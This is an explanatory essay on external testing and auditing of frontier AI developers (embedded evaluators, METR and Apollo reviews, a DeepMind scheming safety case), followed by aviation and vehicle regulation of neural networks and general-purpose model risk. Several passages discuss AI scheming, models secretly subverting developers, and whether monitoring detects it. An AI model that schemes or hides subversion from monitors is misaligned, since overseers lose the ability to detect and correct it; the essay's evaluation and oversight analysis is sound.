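Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could cause harm while the developer is using it internally. (Apollo Research is a company that tests models for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.) Risk also depends on the developer's procedures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month case that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed that the company had left the filters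 off.

Access is of limited use to evaluators without a precise claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single recorded attempt would refute this claim. Apollo will also examine the claim that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which is harder to check because testers can only try the kinds of reasoning they know about.

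An auditor who checks only the developer's claims may miss the most important hazard if the developer left it out, as happened with MCAS. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to set their own criteria as well.

Competence can conflict with independence, because the people who know most about advanced models often work for the companies that build them or have friends who do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to understand how tests of models can go wrong, and not to own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its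 survival, but it helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology.

### What was missing from a Google DeepMind safety case

An outside review can be useful even with very little access. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people, who each worked about one day a week for three months and had only limited contact with the company.

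They praised the case for its clear structure and for stating some of its own weaknesses. But much of the evidence that a safety engineer would expect was missing from the published version:

| Expected evidence | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition of the harm | No threshold for "severe harm" |
| Description of the system | Unclear whether it included tools, long-term memory and safeguards |
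| Description of the environment | "Internal deployment", with no details of which teams would use the model or who would oversee them |
| Limits on validity | No account of what behaviour would make the case invalid |
| Hazard and risk analysis | None published |
| Required rigour | No analysis of how serious a failure would be and how strong the evidence therefore had to be |

The missing environment makes a large difference. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model that a few researchers use in isolation could do much less damage than one that helps write software for all these products.

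The reviewers also challenged Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. The CrowdStrike case refutes the premise as worded, but it was an accident and does not show how easily a model could cause such harm on purpose.

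Google DeepMind may have some of the missing documents internally. It is also unclear whether the company used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research. The review therefore shows that outsiders cannot rely on the published argument, but not that the company's decision was wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more access to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey used as evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion, partly because METR's own tests of the model supplied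 evidence that the report lacked.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It supported the new estimate with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

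In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

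These grounds determine how long the conclusion will last. If a system is safe because it is weak, the argument becomes less convincing as the system improves, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. Safeguards could support a more durable conclusion, but METR found the evidence for them weaker.

METR also read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, and they could not examine the examples themselves.

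Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's report, so they depended on the company's choice of evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

METR had much more internal data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside checker can accept a developer's overall conclusion while disputing whether the developer has reached a point where its own rules call for more caution.

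### The terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged to do the same. The terms their companies announced in October and November differ considerably.

Anthropic brought in six METR staff and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive ones. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

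OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The terms for Apollo and for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are public in some detail through Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

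| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to the agreed task, for four months | Selected models and internal tests, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the published report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
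| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected the findings | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access, although Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, so it is more financially independent than a paid consultant, but OpenAI provides the computing power and the workspace.

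The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because these models get the least outside scrutiny. Transluce will examine at least one of them, and if it found a serious problem, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction protects readers from rumours and careless remarks. But OpenAI can also decline to confirm something embarrassing, and Apollo can then report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

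Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement and the choice of assessors, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. This seems correct on the published terms. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like contract work because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's methods could still reveal problems that behavioural tests miss, but helping a developer improve a model is different from checking the developer's claims for the public.

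Other critics doubt that even Anthropic's terms provide an effective check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would usually have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated.

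Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The evaluators have similar access but lack the examiners' authority, because a bank cannot send its examiners away and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything, but it can put public pressure on the company by publishing its conclusions, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Gyges's criticism is a strong argument against treating METR as a regulator, though the 2026 reviews show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public.

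### The case for redaction and the critics' answer

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because malicious people could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. Outside evaluators are supposed to examine this private evidence and publish their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) determined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In November, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

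Redaction does not always have this effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, except those marked in the text.

Anthropic's reason is plausible as a safety argument, since a published method for speeding up AI research could help a less careful developer. But a company that wanted to protect a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without seeing the evidence. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

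Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential, but do not think this justifies letting developers assess themselves. They propose that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. OpenAI's terms partly match this proposal, because the board's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. It would be better to give the most important evidence to a regulator, which does not answer to the company and could judge whether a redaction protects the public or only the developer.

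### From voluntary access to required audits

In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders with secure access to private information rigorously check a leading developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the developer's practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models used internally, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions.

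In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can provide. AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice then in use. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

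These levels measure something different from the grades in IEC 61508. An independent organisation that sees only what the developer chooses to show it would meet the strictest IEC grade but provide little assurance under the AAL scheme. METR's October review, for example, relied on Anthropic's own report.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for them to disclose financial relationships, and for waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. The proposal's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would probably gain work from it. This is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully,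 though the safeguards would also restrict these organisations.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law answers part of Gyges's objection, because the developers it covers will no longer decide whether to have an audit.

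However, an annual audit is slow for this industry. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, with further reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Without such reviews, if a developer replaced its main model a month after its yearly audit, customers could rely on a report about the old model for the next eleven months.

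## How aviation and road regulators assess learned components

AI developers still choose most of their outside evaluators, whereas aircraft and car makers in Europe cannot sell a product until a regulator has approved it. Those regulators now have to decide what to require when a product contains a neural network. Both industries start from a declared operating domain, a hazard analysis and an outside check, but they differ in how much they allow to depend on a learned component and how much they expect to find out after approval.

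### A runway detector, step by step

EASA's 2024 guidance (Issue 02) includes, as an example, a landing aid that the agency studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. The aid uses a neural network to find the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft.

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They work down one side from the requirements to the code, and up the other through tests at each level. A network's behaviour comes from data and training, so EASA adds a second V for these, which turns the drawing into a W. It calls this approach learning assurance. For a runway detector, with invented figures, the steps are roughly:

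1. Set the requirements and the ODD. The detector must place each corner of the runway within 2 pixels of its true position, in daylight, for paved runways between 300 metres and 5 kilometres away.
2. Derive data requirements from the ODD, such as how many runways, sun angles and types of weather the pictures must include. Collect and label the pictures, then divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing.
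3. Choose and record the network's design and training settings, then train it.
4. Test the trained model on pictures that played no part in training, and check that small changes to a picture do not move the corners far.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Test the converted model on that computer, first alone and then as part of the landing system.
7. Have people independent of the developers check the data and the training, and confirm that the evidence covers every requirement.

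One landing produces hundreds of nearly identical frames, so if engineers shuffle all the frames before dividing them into training and test sets, the test set will contain near copies of the training pictures and the score will be too high. They can avoid this by keeping whole runways out of the training set, but the strength of the evidence then depends on the number of runways held out. A perfect score on 20 unseen runways, chosen at random, shows with 95% confidence only that the detector works on at least 86% of runways, because 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.86. Showing that it works on at least 99% would take a perfect score on 299 runways.

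The second round of testing is necessary because conversion can change the model's outputs. Developers often train networks with 32-bit numbers, while a small onboard computer may use 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values. If the picture is 512 pixels wide, rounding a corner's horizontal position to one of 256 values can shift it by 1 pixel, which is half the permitted error. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, 1 pixel covers about 7 metres at a distance of 3 kilometres.

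### Limits by criticality

Careful development cannot guarantee what a network will learn, so EASA also limited how much could depend on one. In Issue 02, EASA did not expect to accept learned components at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A detector that guided landings in thick fog by itself would probably be excluded, because the pilots could not see the runway to correct its errors. The same detector might qualify as an aid for pilots who can already see the runway.

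Aircraft designers can sometimes meet a high assurance level by combining independent parts that each meet a lower one. EASA did not allow this for learned components. The restriction seems justified, since two networks may fail on the same images, like the two pedestrian detectors in the earlier example.

Issue 02 also covers only frozen models, which stop learning before they enter service, so the model in use is the one the testers examined.

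These limits bring the safety claim closer to what the evidence can support, but they exclude the uses where automation might help most, such as landing when pilots cannot see. EASA planned to revisit the exclusion of levels A and B as experience grew. The guidance is not a rule, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

### From guidance to rules

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal to turn this guidance into rules. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them, and leaves the details for each branch of aviation to a later proposal.

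In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance, with comments due by 12 August. It makes three additions, and each changes what a checker has to examine.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, usually in a simulator, so there may be no set of labelled images to inspect. Assessors would have to check whether the simulator resembles real flight. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and knowledge, which people can read. EASA noted in 2024 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards such methods.

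The third addition is advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. This removes the main safeguard in the landing example, a pilot who can look out of the window. Designers would need to replace that safeguard with a monitor or a separate backup system, and show that the replacement works.

A joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a matching technical standard for industry, ED-324 (ARP6983 at SAE), with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first version deals with models trained in advance on labelled data, so it will not cover everything in Proposed Issue 03.

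### The European rule for driverless vehicles

Road regulators cannot restrict learned components in driverless cars to an advisory role, because there is no driver to fall back on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows these components to control the vehicle but restricts where it may drive. It covers vehicles that serve a fixed area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves.

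The manufacturer declares the ODD. The vehicle must detect when it is about to leave the ODD and bring itself to a minimal risk condition at the boundary. The risk to passengers and other road users must be no higher than with human drivers in comparable services.

The manufacturer has to consider ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures of the vehicle. For some critical situations, the regulation sets a minimum performance:

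| Situation | Required result |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | No collision |
| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h, and the automated vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h | No collision |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle | Impact speed reduced by at least 20 km/h |
| Another vehicle cuts in | No collision if there was enough time to brake |

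"Enough time" has an exact definition. If v is the speed at which the gap is closing, the time to collision must be more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here β is the vehicle's maximum braking, 6 metres per second squared for an ordinary car. The reaction time ρ is 0.1 seconds, and τ, the time the brakes take to reach full force, is 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car cuts in travelling 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) slower than the automated car. The limit is 11.1/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or about 1.18 seconds, equivalent to a gap of 13 metres. If the gap is larger, and the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the automated car must avoid a collision.

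The regulation applies this limit in all weather, but a car cannot brake at 6 metres per second squared on snow. A manufacturer that wanted to include snow in its ODD would have to justify different figures, and many will presumably exclude snow.

Applied to the Cruise crash, the formula gives a limit of 0.94 seconds at 30 km/h. The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, so a rule of this kind would not have required the car to avoid her. The regulation also requires a vehicle to aim to stop safely after a crash, and lets it resume normal driving only once the system's own checks or an operator have confirmed that it is in a safe state. Even this might not have prevented the dragging, because Cruise's car had no hardware fault for a self-check to find and it moved off in order to pull over. Requiring confirmation from a person would be safer but would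 leave more cars blocking the road.

Blocking the road can count against a vehicle's approval, because tests must confirm that vehicles do not obstruct traffic by stopping too often. If a vehicle relies on remote staff, the test scenarios must include failures of that support, so an authority could ask what happens when a thousand cars request help at once, the problem that stranded Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco.

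### Checking the manufacturer as well as the vehicle

Tests can cover only some situations, so the authority also inspects the manufacturer's hazard analysis. The regulation lists FMEA, fault trees and STPA as suitable methods and requires the manufacturer to work both from hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. The analysis must also cover foreseeable misuse, loss of connection and mistakes by remote operators.

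The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has put it into practice. It also checks how the vehicle reacts to a fault in any one unit, such as a sensor. The manufacturer keeps some confidential analysis, but inspectors have a right to read it on site. METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate for this kind of access.

The manufacturer's safety management system needs its own certificate, valid for at most three years. To get one, the manufacturer must show it has working processes for design, testing, tracking failures and correcting problems after sale. This audit matters for a learned system because the authority cannot inspect every update as thoroughly as the original vehicle. But a company can follow good procedures and still miss a hazard, so the audit cannot replace tests of the vehicle.

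### Evidence that arrives after approval

For vehicles entering the market, the European Commission suggests an overall limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this limit takes 30 million hours of operation without a death. Until 2026, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. If a company added 1,500 vehicles at the start of every year and ran each for 10 hours a day, it would need almost three years to reach 30 million hours. To have this evidence before approval, it would have to drive an equally large fleet somewhere else.

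The regulation therefore relies on reports from vehicles in service. Manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay. Within a month, they must report problems that need correcting, which can include driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a minimal risk condition. An annual report must show that performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. If it is not, the original argument was wrong or conditions have changed.

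Unlike EASA's guidance, the regulation also allows for systems that continue to learn, and it requires manufacturers to document how they process the data. In-service reports are even more important for such systems.

In March 2026, the European Commission allowed unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*). They may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people and obstacles in their path. Starting large-scale use with slow vehicles is sensible, because they can stop in a short distance and their crashes are less likely to kill.

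However, one of the parking tests has a weakness, because the manufacturer specifies the size of the test object. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the vehicle's path, meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If the system could not detect a crawling child, a test with a larger object would not reveal this. The authority can request additional scenarios within the ODD, and one with an object the size of a crawling child would be a good choice.

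### The UN rules and Britain's principles

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible.

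Countries belong to different vehicle agreements, so there are two instruments. One is a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes as combining virtual, track and road tests with a safety case and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft did not set a single performance threshold. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

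Assessment by safety case gives manufacturers more freedom to design new systems, but it also makes the result depend more on the assessor. Two authorities may reach different conclusions from the same safety case, whereas they should agree when applying the same pass mark. Under mutual recognition, one authority's approval can allow vehicles onto another country's roads, so these differences concern every country involved.

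The UN Regulation cannot count as adopted before late January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft, which the Secretary-General received on 28 July. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning but does not regard them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

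Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles are still in draft. The Act also provides for monitoring vehicles in service and for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame.

Whether an automated vehicle meets a safety standard can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. The EU regulation compares it with a manually driven vehicle, and average crash figures include crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, a system that crashes 30% less often than average would meet a standard based on the average driver but fail one based on careful drivers.

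### Is deployment an experiment on the public?

Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues that the European approach has removed the boundary between testing and use. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) starts from three reasons the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave for why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm. Companies keep it secret, most people lack the training to read it, and machine learning can produce methods that even experts find hard to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth reason for physical systems, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle meets other people on an open road.

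In Eriksson's analysis, the EU regulation responds to these problems in three ways. It limits vehicles to an ODD, tests how the whole system behaves rather than how its parts work, and moves more of the assessment onto public roads and into the period after sale. The uncertainty therefore remains after approval. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology, and the public become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

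The calculation for 30 million hours supports much of this description, because only large-scale use can provide evidence of such a low death rate. Researchers normally need participants' consent for a medical trial, whereas pedestrians cannot easily avoid walking past a driverless taxi, even though passengers can decline to ride in one.

The case for learning in service is that simulations include only what their designers thought of. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) describes a Google test car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. It argues that no plausible simulation would have included this scene, so developers must test on public streets and accept some risk to the people there. The paper also argues for sharing vehicle data with the public, which would give those people something in return.

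Keeping automated vehicles off the road until the evidence is complete would also lead to avoidable injuries if they cause fewer injuries than human drivers, as Waymo's record suggests. This argument depends on evidence that the vehicles are already fairly safe where they will drive, so it gives little support to a new system without a record.

Eriksson's criticism is therefore strongest as an argument about how to run the experiment. Regulators can start with few vehicles and low speeds, as the EU has done, and expand only if the results are good. They could also publish the results and decide in advance what crash rate would lead them to suspend approval, so that a manufacturer can't justify continuing after every crash by calling it a lesson.

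### The dispute over Tesla's supervised system

European governments are arguing over this kind of evidence. Tesla wants EU-wide approval for the system it sells in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must supervise it, so the rules for fully automated vehicles do not apply.

The Dutch regulator provisionally approved Tesla's assisted-driving system in April, and almost twelve other countries have accepted it since then, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. EU law allows such approvals for new technology that does not fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. Approval for the whole EU requires votes from 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the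 EU's population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, counts 12 states in favour after Italy's endorsement.

*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister is among Tesla's supporters and wants the system approved quickly. Tesla argues that cars using the system in North America have far fewer collisions per mile than the US average. In late 2025 it put their rate of major collisions at about one seventh of that average.

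This evidence is relevant, but it does not establish that the software drives well. The cars are newer than average and have automatic emergency braking, drivers choose when to switch the system on, and European roads differ from American ones. The figures also measure the software and its human supervisor together, and better software could make the combination less safe. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and drivers correct 99% of them, so that one goes uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres. If an update reduces mistakes to one every 10,000 kilometres but bored drivers then correct only 80%, one goes uncorrected every 50,000 kilometres.

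*Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) argues that monitoring has not kept up with software that can overtake without any action by the driver. Avenoso heads the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the European Commission wants safety-related changes before EU-wide approval.

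Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that in November the Dutch regulator accepted Tesla's request to reduce how far its FSD system may exceed speed limits. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h. This shortens the stopping distance from 57 to 35 metres, assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The change is a clear improvement, but it came seven months after the first approval, which fits Eriksson's description of rules and technology that keep changing during use.

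The vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects approval in December, as reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026). To judge whether the system is as safe as the law requires, the member states would need to know how often European drivers have had to intervene and how often they did so too late, with separate figures for motorways, country roads and cities. If Tesla and the Dutch regulator published these figures, outside researchers could check them too.

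## Models offered without a defined use

Aviation and road regulators begin with a declared operating domain, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually has none to declare. The same language model may draft a wedding speech, explain a blood test and write code for a water pump. Engineers disagree about how much anyone can say about the model's safety without knowing what it will be used for.

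### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the overall safety of such a model. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A risk combines the likelihood of a hazard with the severity of the harm.
2. Both depend on the application. An invented fact in a wedding speech is embarrassing, but an invented dose can kill.
3. A general-purpose model has an indefinite number of applications, so nobody can list all its hazards.
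4. Without such a list, nobody can assess the model's overall safety.
5. Each intended use therefore needs its own risk assessment. This holds even when two uses share a hazard, because its causes and consequences may differ.

Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, in which an authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard assessment covers "generic" vehicles of every kind. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first work out how to test a model for every conceivable task.

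The comparison with aircraft is a good one, except that an aircraft's design limits what its owner can do with it, while anyone can give a language model a new task by typing a sentence. Approving a model for one use would therefore mean little unless something also prevented other uses.

### An operating domain for AI in general

Khlaaf proposes extending the ODD from driving to other AI systems, with five categories:

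| Category | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Health, law, finance, journalism |
| Users and agents | People who use, build or review the system, or whom it affects | End user, data subject, data labeller |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system may harm more than others | Age, disability, language, race |
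| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Data, computing power, money, staff |

For each hazard, assessors fill in every category, even where they expect no risk. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. In this entry, the application is health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the effect is a higher risk of missed cancers on darker skin. Khlaaf rates the hazard "critical", the second most severe of four grades, and "probable", the second most frequent of five. Assessors rate it again after each attempt to reduce it.

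They also have to consider how the categories interact. Leaving out the vector and counting only the main entries, multiplying 17 applications by 8 kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets gives 18,088 combinations. At five minutes each, one person could go through them in about 1,500 hours, which is less than a working year. But the task is still intractable because an entry such as "health" contains a huge number of different uses, from summarising a letter to advising a teenager on how to fast.

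The taxonomy is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. A monitor could check whether rain exceeded the 10 mm/h permitted by the park shuttle's ODD, but the categories "health" and "end user" give it nothing to measure. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add narrower categories and leaves estimating likelihoods to future research.

### The curse of flexibility

Software was difficult to specify long before language models. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes what Nancy Leveson, the designer of STPA, called the curse of flexibility. Nothing physical limits software the way the strength of materials limits a bridge, so designers keep adding functions until the system becomes too complex for people to understand. Leveson traced nearly all serious accidents involving software over a twenty-year period to flawed requirements, not coding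 errors. The worst problems arose when nobody understood what the software should or should not do.

Dobbe considers large language models the best illustration of this problem and calls them "unsafe by design", because they are so flexible and developers struggle to impose safety requirements on them. The phrase goes too far because the lack of a requirement does not itself make a system harmful, and Manheim's original claim about missing standards has the same flaw. But Dobbe seems right about the underlying problem, since the flexibility that makes these models useful also makes it hard to define failure.

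According to Dobbe, outsourcing makes the problem worse because requirements get lost in the added steps between the people who understand the setting and the people who write the software. The gap is even larger when a hospital buys access to a general-purpose model, because the model's developer never wrote requirements for that hospital's wards.

### The same model in two jobs

Take one language model and two ways of offering it. In the first, the developer provides it as an open assistant that anyone can ask about anything. In the second, a hospital uses it to summarise discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what the hospital found and which treatments it changed. The ward doctor who wrote the letter checks the summary before sending it. The hospital can then specify many things that the developer of the open assistant cannot:

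| | Open assistant | Discharge summaries in one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any text or image | Typed letters in English, up to four pages, from adult wards |
| Output | Anything | Five fields: diagnosis, changes to medicines, allergies, results still awaited, follow-up |
| Users | Anyone, including children | Ward doctors and family doctors |
| Excluded cases | Whatever the usage policy prohibits | Children, maternity patients, scanned letters |
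| Failures | Depend on the question and the reader | A missing item, an invented item, a wrong dose, the wrong patient |
| Frequency of each situation | Known only from past use, and may change at any time | Countable from last year's letters |
| Response outside the domain | Answer, refuse or warn | Send the letter without a summary |
| Model version | Changes when the developer updates it | Fixed by contract until the hospital has tested a new one |

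Once the hospital has defined the failures, it can also set a tolerable rate for them. Suppose it sends 20,000 letters a year and wants no more than one seriously wrong summary a year to reach a family doctor. If ward doctors catch nine in ten serious errors, the model may get at most 1 in 2,000 summaries seriously wrong. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 summaries without a serious error, by the rule for failure-free tests. If an expert needs five minutes to compare each summary with its letter, the test takes 500 hours, which is expensive but possible.

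The result depends on how carefully the doctors check. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. If tired doctors catch only half the errors, the model must make a serious error in no more than 1 of every 10,000 summaries. The hospital would then need 30,000 tests without a serious error, more than it could get from a year's letters.

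Narrowing the use also removes some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice system does not need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, and designers can prevent it from doing so. The designers of the hospital's summariser can go further by giving users nowhere to type a question.

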